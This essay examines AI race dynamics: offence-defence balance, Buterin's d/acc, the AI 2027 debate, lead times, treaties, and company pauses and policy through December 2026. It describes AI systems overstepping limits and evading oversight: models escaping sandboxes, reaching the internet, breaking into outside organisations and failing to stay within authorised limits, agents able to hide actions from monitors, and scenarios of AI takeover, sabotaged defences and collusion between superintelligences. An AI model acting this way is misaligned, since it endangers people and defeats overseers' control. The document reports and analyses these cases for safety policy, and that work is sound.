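If AI makes it easy for everybody to search software thoroughly for bugs, software should eventually become harder to attack, but only if everybody does the searching. If the attacker finds 99 per cent of the bugs and the developer finds and fixes half, the attacker can still use about 50 of every 100. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this objection to the hopeful reading of Garfinkel and Dafoe. Leading technology companies will probably invest in defence, but that will do little to help organisations that don't.

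Other kinds of conflict may not follow the pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence does, though they think defence against swarms of drones might. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a model of AI in cybersecurity in which the trend can run the other way. The model compares how much one more unit of investment achieves for each side. The defender may start with the advantage, but the attacker's AI can also wear down existing defences, and the more the defender has spent, the more there is to wear down. The defender's advantage can therefore shrink as its spending grows.

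Biology looks worse for defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity, and that AI may increase it. Even a lead in AI may give defenders little protection. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that a very capable protein-predicting model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody developed with a weaker model.

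Technologies that favour attack make destruction more likely, which is bad for everyone, but they don't especially help the leader. A weak party that can do terrible damage is hard to dominate unless the leader can disarm it first, so these technologies may make lasting rule by one party harder.

### Armour for small and slow parties

Vitalik Buterin wants to tilt the balance towards defence by speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. He calls this programme d/acc, short for defensive (or decentralised, or differential) acceleration.

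The idea starts from geography. Switzerland's mountains and the seas around island states made invasion difficult but left trade fairly easy. Communities in the South-East Asian highlands called Zomia used mountains to stay independent of nearby states, while the open Eurasian steppe offered no such protection. Terrain helps slower parties because people behind a mountain range don't have to match an invader's army or react as fast as it moves. Secure software can offer similar protection. Good encryption protects a village shop as well as it protects a ministry, and it keeps working when no one is watching.

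Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, gives most detail on defences in biology, computing and information, though his list also includes infrastructure that would keep people supplied if long-distance trade broke down. In biology, he proposes cleaner indoor air, devices that quickly detect whether someone is infected, and ways to strengthen the immune system. He guesses that these could cut the spread of an airborne disease by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, or 18 altogether. A person with measles infects roughly 15 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would bring that number below one and the outbreak would die out.

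The arithmetic holds only if nearly everybody is covered, though. If each measure reached only half the transmission it was meant to prevent, together they would cut transmission about threefold, and each measles case would still infect five people. One reader of Buterin's essay guessed that fewer than 1 per cent of people would prepare in advance. Putting filters in public buildings would help more than relying on enthusiasts to prepare.

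Buterin admits that he is more optimistic about computer security than most security experts. If only an attacker had a superintelligent bug-finder, they would find plenty of bugs. But once such tools were openly available, developers could run them before releasing any code (the bottom row of the table). He expects bugs to survive where people have trouble saying exactly what they want a program to do, and in software that doesn't matter much for security. He thinks neither exception covers the systems that keep people alive. Hardware would need similar checks, because secure code is little use on a chip with a hidden flaw.

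He wants people to have AI on their own devices that acts in their interests and warns them about manipulation. A Taiwanese app already checks messages on a user's phone for false rumours and suspicious links. If time is short, he thinks it would be enough to protect the politicians, officials and programmers who make the main decisions.

All this requires slower parties to have good AI of their own, so Buterin also wants technology to spread widely enough to keep a balance of power. He thinks defence is hopeless precisely when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. That makes him wary of American laboratories that want to win a race against China, and of people who oppose open models, which anyone can download and run. But he doesn't think that releasing the most advanced AI openly justifies developing it faster.

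Attackers can download open models too, and another reader pointed out that volunteers already remove the safeguards from many of them. That risk seems worth taking in software, where defenders with the same tools may eventually win, but it is much harder to accept in biology if attackers keep their advantage there.

Small parties may also still depend on large ones for their defences, just as a village that runs on solar panels depends on a big factory to make them.

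### The argument over *AI 2027*

Buterin developed these arguments in reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one ending, developers race ahead with misaligned AI, and a system called Consensus-1 comes to control the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities and kills almost everyone.

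Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers in this scenario while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though doctors cure cancer by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put filters, lamps and sensors in buildings by then. The defences don't have to save everybody, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position.

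He sets three conditions. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack every country's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody tries to resist.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly AI could foil any particular attack with enough preparation, and that real events would probably be messier than his scenario. But he feared that a friendly AI six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy the weaker one had missed or sabotage its countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But at least one of them would still need an aligned AI, and he expected alignment to set a company back by more than three months. For example, a company that started one month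 behind and spent four months on alignment would end up five months behind.

Three other AI risk researchers, Tom Davidson, Abram Demski and Lukas Finnveden, joined the discussion. Davidson thought six months would be fine, because both a takeover and the defences against it would require years of physical construction. If he is right, a world where only one laboratory had solved alignment would be safer than Kokotajlo supposed, and merging all the laboratories into one project would be a mistake.

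Kokotajlo also doubted that good defences would be enough in a war. A French electricity grid that no AI could hack would not protect France from an army of robots built in the United States and China. Buterin's case is therefore stronger against a sudden strike than against a long war with a much larger economy.

Demski's objection is more fundamental because it doesn't depend on the size of the lead. In the scenario, the best AI systems are all allied, and people would rely on them to design their defences. The systems could fail to produce the one defence that would stop them, or produce a poor version of it. Having hundreds of AI companies might not help if they all trained their systems on similar data with similar methods.

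Davidson proposed that a company test its AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects, asking human experts for their own list, and becoming suspicious if the AI had missed an excellent idea. Kokotajlo thought the evidence would be too ambiguous. He said outsiders can already list reforms that OpenAI could adopt to avoid gathering too much power, but the company's failure to adopt them hasn't convinced the public that it has bad intentions. Finnveden replied that pressure would have a substantial effect if nearly everyone in the company applied it. Kokotajlo accepted this but expected the company's leaders to trust their AI.

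Finnveden raised the related danger that several misaligned superintelligences might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the world's resources. Another participant thought one of them might prefer to help people defeat the rest in return for, say, 80 per cent of all future resources, since a three-way split would give it only a third. Davidson added that people can back their promises with courts and other legal institutions, whereas an AI that plans to break the law gives its partners little reason to trust it.

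A third of the resources from a reliable partner is worth more than 80 per cent from one who may not deliver. Finnveden thought people would probably not make such an offer even if it would prevent a takeover. Thane Ruthenis, another participant, argued that ordinary people could neither verify nor enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which would betray them once it no longer needed them.

Demski and Finnveden seem to have found the more important question, which is whether any advanced AI is on people's side. If the second-strongest AI is, it matters a great deal whether it is three months behind or twelve, but if none is, closing the gap doesn't help people. A slow country that bought all its defensive AI from the leader would have this problem too, even if its own officials approved every step.

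It is also uncertain whether anybody would build the defences in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it before the problem appeared. Buterin has shown that a second-place AI could probably do a lot to protect people, but companies and governments still have to decide to use it that way.

### What six months are worth

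A six-month lead matters more the faster technology improves. If capabilities double once a year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as a follower six months behind. If they double every four months, the leader is 2.8 times as capable, and if they double every month, 64 times.

In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo tried to estimate how long a lead would have to be for domination. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If AI made progress 10 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of three years should have the same effect, and if it made progress 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough. At those rates, six months would be equivalent to between 5 and 50 years of industrial progress.

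He later realised that his argument had mistakenly treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get further apart as they accelerate, but the second still passes each point three seconds after the first. If most of their acceleration comes from a wind behind both, the gap in seconds shrinks. Published research is like that wind because it helps everyone. When a leader makes only a small part of the discoveries it uses, faster progress makes each month of its lead more valuable but shortens the lead.

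Secrecy can prolong a lead. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. The United States did not take over the world in those four years, partly because it had few bombs at first and partly because it chose not to. This precedent is somewhat reassuring, but an AI with different aims might choose otherwise.

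In 2025 the leading AI companies seemed close together. A participant in the *AI 2027* discussion noted that OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and xAI's Grok 4 came out within three months of one another, and that all three had begun to make progress on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. That is about the gap Kokotajlo hoped for. But release dates don't show what a company has not released, and systems that solve some of the same puzzles may differ a lot in other ways.

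Construction time can matter as much as the gap between models. Suppose the leader needs three years to build the means of attack, and a follower who starts six months later needs three years to install its defences. The follower is exposed for six months, but has had years to notice what the leader was building. If robots cut both jobs to three months, the leader finishes before the follower starts. Davidson's reply to Kokotajlo is convincing if construction is slow, but much less so in a world like that of *AI 2027*, where robots build very fast.

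Defence is also a larger job than attack, since the attack in the scenario takes a dozen releases while the defence needs equipment in millions of buildings. The slower party's best answer is to start early on defences that don't require superintelligence. Air filters would also reduce ordinary flu, so a country could install them now without being sure it will ever need them against an AI.

### Holding territory in space

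Over a much longer period, a civilisation that keeps its people in charge might settle some star systems and then meet civilisations that expand faster. Whether it could keep those systems depends on the offence-defence balance in space, which nobody has been able to test.

Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that space warfare favours defence, which surprises him. If offence has the advantage instead, a peaceful civilisation couldn't set aside a small part of its resources for protection and enjoy the rest. It would have to keep building weapons for as long as its neighbours did, and neighbours with locust-like values might never agree to stop.

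Some simple physics supports each side. An attacker has to carry its equipment across light years, while the defender can draw on the full output of its star. But a one-kilogram object travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light has about as much kinetic energy as 130 million tonnes of TNT would release, more than twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded. If an attacker launched it from ten light years away, light from the launch would arrive only about 37 days before the object. A planet can't move out of the way, though many small, scattered habitats might survive. An attacker that wants to use a star system also gains much less from wrecking it than from capturing it.

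A commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated about an 80 per cent chance that space favours defence in most respects, and concluded that letting locust-like agents expand freely might lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. That seems too optimistic for a slow civilisation, because strong defences only protect territory it already holds. If faster expanders had claimed 70 per cent of the reachable galaxies before it arrived, it could keep at most 30 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance of defending them, and nothing left otherwise, its expected share would be at most 24 per cent.

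The same commenter mentioned a danger that no local defence could stop. Physicists have speculated that empty space might collapse into a more stable state, a process called vacuum decay, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If an agent with few resources could set it off, a civilisation would be safe only if somebody prevented it everywhere. The 80 per cent is one person's guess and isn't based on a model of how such a war would go. Carlsmith also doubts that competitors can be put in a single ranking from weakest to strongest. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. Similarly, a civilisation that expands slowly might still be very good at holding on to what it has.

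## Whether restraint can be agreed and enforced

A country that went slowly would have much less to fear from a rival that agreed to do the same. Vinge thought no such agreement could last, because advances in automation are so valuable that somebody would always break it. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, thinks economic forces are weaker than Vinge supposed. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear power, gene editing and geoengineering. From the 1970s to the 2000s, for example, the US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines, although strep A was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

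People can also neglect a valuable technology for years without any ban. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace thinks people who worry about AI tend to treat every pressure as unlimited, and so to count a temporary delay as no delay.

Restraint doesn't always need a treaty. Hardly anybody eats sand, because hardly anybody would gain by it, and people avoid wearing Victorian clothes in the street mainly because nobody else wears them. Grace thinks caution about AI could spread similarly, through good information about the danger and through social disapproval.

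### Three technologies that people held back

After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, many countries soon banned cloning to produce a human baby, giving up a possible way for some infertile people to have a genetically related child. A skilled fertility clinic could have tried it anyway, especially in a country without a ban. One company claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never offered proof. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so cloning a person may well be possible by now, but nobody has shown they have done it.

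Cloning was fairly easy to give up, though. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and most infertile couples had better options. A scientist who succeeded could also expect to be punished. Grace mentions a man in China who went to prison for editing babies' genes.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a harder test, because some armies wanted what it banned. Its members agreed not to develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. Cheating was hard to detect, since the treaty provided no inspectors and a vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western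 governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

The Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop a determined cheat, but the countries that kept their promise suffered little. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, and still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gave up advanced AI while a rival secretly built it might have no comparable deterrent.

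The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, held back gun technology even though it had already won battles. Portuguese traders had brought guns in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using thousands of them. The shoguns required licences for gun-making, and demand fell as the country stayed at peace. Regional lords could have cheated, but the shoguns made them spend much of their time in the capital and leave their families there as hostages. For a long time hardly anyone improved guns, but Japan did not give them up entirely. Lords kept them in their armouries, and farmers used them to scare animals away from crops.

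Japan's restraint on guns lasted about two centuries. The shoguns controlled nearly everyone in Japan who could have broken it, but nobody outside the country. When American warships arrived in 1853, most Japanese guns still worked much like those of 1543, and the government soon had to sign a treaty it didn't want.

### Whether any of them was worth as much as AI

None of these technologies promised profits close to those investors hope for from AI, and biological weapons earned nothing. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Anthropic claims a total addressable market (the most that all its possible customers might spend) of $30 trillion. That figure is a sales pitch, but even one per cent of it would be $300 billion, which is more than human cloning would ever have earned.

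Nuclear power is a better comparison, because electricity is very valuable. But countries that stopped building reactors could burn coal and gas instead, whereas a company that gives up AI agents may have to go back to people who cost more and work more slowly. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of humans, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. But they would have to wait about twenty years for the children to grow up, while a developer can earn money from an AI system on the day of its release.

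Grace's argument works best for the most dangerous systems. If a superintelligence would probably kill its builders, they have no reason to build it, though they might still do so by mistake. But weaker systems are very profitable, and each may be only slightly more dangerous than the last. A company could have good reasons to take every step except the final one, without knowing which step that is.

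### The pauses of 2026

A policy change at Anthropic in 2026 gave some evidence of how much caution AI companies would accept on their own. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, even if its competitors continued. In February it dropped that pledge, and under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. This is close to what Roussel and colleagues' model predicts, in which a leader can pause but a follower races.

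In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Some of the training stopped for two weeks, and OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

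In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

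These steps are only weak evidence that companies will make sacrifices for safety. A company that can't keep its agents off the internet has selfish reasons to stop, including the risk of lawsuits and of damage to its own systems. An 11-day pause to repair a fault is also very different from a long delay to find out whether a working system can be trusted.

Anthropic's decision in November is a better test, because the company said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It also held back new frontier releases until it got better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Anthropic, reports that the company's head, Dario Amodei, called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories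 are rarely more than a few months apart. If capabilities double every four months, a six-week delay would leave a company about 21 per cent less capable than it would otherwise have been, and an 11-day delay about 6 per cent.

It is too early to say whether rivals gained from Anthropic's delay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said that the last one ranked first on an index of coding agents. But it had almost certainly begun training them before the delay, so the releases show only that Google kept going. Any benefit would appear in 2027. Investors didn't punish Anthropic for the delay, since its shares rose 5 per cent on the day it was announced, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

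Anthropic had also released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier that month. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. Amodei defends the company by arguing that good practices spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

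In Grace's model, caution can be the better choice for a similar reason. Unaligned AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. One developer puts everything into speed. A second would have an even chance of winning if it did the same, and no chance if it put everything into safety. It should still choose safety, because the faster developer would get half the benefit of the second's safety work. Grace doesn't think the model is very good, and the result depends on the winner using the loser's safety research. But it does show that a company that works on safety can sometimes help more than it would by winning the race carelessly, even if it loses.

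### What each proposal would have to check

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous agents would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

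The first of Amodei's three proposed steps is to give outside evaluators continuing access to each company, much like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Government supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic has adopted this step alone, and six researchers from the evaluation organisation METR have had such access since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026).

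Such evaluators can find flaws that a company has missed. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness at OpenAI that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. Evaluators also can't inspect a project that nobody has told them about, so they are much better at checking a company that wants to keep its promises than at catching one that doesn't.

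Amodei's second step is for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. He says they would need government help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Rivals that agree to hold back products can easily break competition law. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. An agreement would also have to cover what companies do internally, because a company that only withheld capabilities could look cautious while using its best system to design the next one.

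Amodei later proposed a legal "speed limit" to address this problem. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop a more advanced one. Anthropic now waits 14 days, with an exemption for safety work. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six and a 14-day wait about 26, however fast the machines become. The limit would hardly slow a company that needs many months for each generation, but it would slow development greatly if AI cut that time to a week.

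To enforce the wait, inspectors would have to know when a company finished training a model and which model did each piece of research. They would also need a good definition of a new model. Otherwise a company could release a long series of small updates and say that none was powerful enough to count.

Amodei's third step is international agreement, which is harder to verify because governments can hide projects from foreigners. To address this, Aguirre proposes limiting training to 10²⁷ operations, and running a system to 10²⁰ operations a second. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, reaching the training limit would take 100,000 chips almost four months. Inspectors would have to count advanced chips, locate them and check how much computing each training run used. A data centre with that many chips needs so much electricity and cooling that it would be much harder to disguise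 than a biological weapons plant.

Aguirre also wants developers to face much stricter legal liability for AGI, which he defines partly by its high autonomy. Autonomy is harder to verify than computing power because it can depend on a system's settings, and an inspector would need to see how people use the system. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful without some of this checking, but courts can award damages only after the harm has happened, and only if someone is still able to sue.

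Imperfect inspections can be enough if cheating takes a long time. Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret project. A project that needs 18 months has a 15 per cent chance of finishing undiscovered, but one that needs only six months has a 53 per cent chance. A secret project needs less time if everybody is already close to superintelligence when they stop. This is a reason to stop early, as Aguirre wants, rather than just before superintelligence, as Bostrom suggests.

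Buterin has proposed building an off switch into AI chips. Large-scale AI hardware would run only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the three bodies couldn't stop one country while letting another continue. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. A training run that takes three months on all of a developer's chips would take two and a half years on 10 per cent of them, and 25 years on 1 per cent.

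For this pause, inspectors would have to check that every factory fitted the lock, that nobody had removed it and that nobody had a large stock of older chips without one, but nobody would need to know what a chip was computing. Inspectors would have to finish most of these checks before the crisis, because the lock can't restrict chips that countries have already bought without it.

### The political position in December 2026

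In the United States, the main national commitments were still voluntary in December 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

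He now wants Congress to pass a law with the speed limit, compulsory risk assessments, independent testing and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they go further. But he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of a law, but Trump could veto it.

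The companies' support also makes some people suspicious. Karpf accepts that the race is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning. OpenAI says the pace of AI should be a democratic decision, not one for any single laboratory. That position is easy to take while no law exists. The companies will show whether they mean it when they have to support or oppose a law that would cost them money.

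In September, the United States and China agreed to open a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to create a channel for reporting serious incidents. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. These measures do not limit what either country may build.

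Bessent said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Even a written promise would be hard to verify. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos but not to tell whether a person chose a drone's target, and a software update could quickly remove that person from the decision.

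The United States and China are also still competing hard. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the meeting produced no major breakthrough and came days after Washington moved to tighten China's access to AI technology. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while still restricting its access to chips, and that he argues a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. China might reasonably see this as a request to stay in second place. In a stag hunt, both sides have to prefer mutual restraint to a race, but a country that expects restraint to make its disadvantage permanent may prefer to race.

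Grace suggests that China could be the first to propose that it and the United States both slow down. If the United States would pass laws against dangerous AI but holds back for fear of China, it would probably welcome the proposal. That depends on whether American politicians mean what they say about China. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so he might refuse even if China offered.

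The Toda Peace Institute argues that an agreement among democracies would be too narrow. It wants a United Nations process that draws on experience with arms control. It also wants an authority with wider legitimacy that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Such a body would be better able to stop a race between countries, but it would need real power over their governments.

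### The danger of an enforcer

An authority that could stop anyone from building advanced AI might become a tyranny. Carlsmith raises this danger when discussing competition between values over the very long run, not a pause in 2026, but it applies to any lasting limit. He compares the enforcer to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children to stop them from overthrowing him. He says people who want more control usually picture their favourite version of it and may get something much worse.

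The control needed to enforce restraint could be totalitarian, or just incompetent and stagnant, like a guild that keeps out anyone who does the work better. It might also stop people from learning and experimenting, which would be a serious loss if the purpose of waiting is to become wiser. Carlsmith isn't sure such control is possible, because the enforcer would need great foresight and would have to prevent internal conflict.

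Tokugawa Japan had some of these problems. The shoguns kept the peace for more than two centuries, but they held families hostage, forbade their subjects to leave the country and fell badly behind in weapons. Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb that the sky is high and the emperor is far away, meaning that even a despot can't watch every corner of a large empire. An AI-powered enforcer could be much harder to escape, because AI surveillance could cover every corner.

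Regulators might also misuse a smaller amount of power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would control the off switch. He also thinks large companies would write the rules to keep smaller ones out. These are good arguments for courts, elections and limited powers, but they are less convincing against regulation altogether, because a company that controlled a superintelligence would be even harder to hold to account than a regulator.

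The longer a limit has to last, the more power its enforcer needs. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed to train a dangerous system every year. A system that takes 100,000 chips almost four months to train today would take about 98 chips the same time after ten years. After twenty years, a single chip could train it in 11 days. Inspectors who had once visited a few large data centres would have to search offices and homes. Governments could slow this down by restricting research into better methods, but they would then need power over research as well as hardware.

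A halt of two or three years therefore threatens freedom much less than a permanent ban would. But it is also much less useful to people who want to wait for a generation of enhanced researchers to grow up, because they would need the halt to last through the years when enforcing it without a police state would be hardest.

In 2023 Buterin asked his followers whether a technology too dangerous for everyone to use freely should be monopolized by one party or delayed by ten years. He ran the polls on three platforms and named three possible monopolists, and large majorities chose the delay every time. These were informal polls of people who follow Buterin, so they are weak evidence of what the public thinks. They also don't show whether anyone could enforce a delay that people accepted.

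The choice may be less clear-cut than the polls suggested, because whoever enforces a ten-year delay could end up with a monopoly on force or on the technology itself. Buterin's chip signatures would reduce this danger, since the three bodies could stop everybody but couldn't secretly let a favourite continue. But any one of them could refuse to sign after the emergency had passed and keep the world's AI hardware switched off indefinitely.
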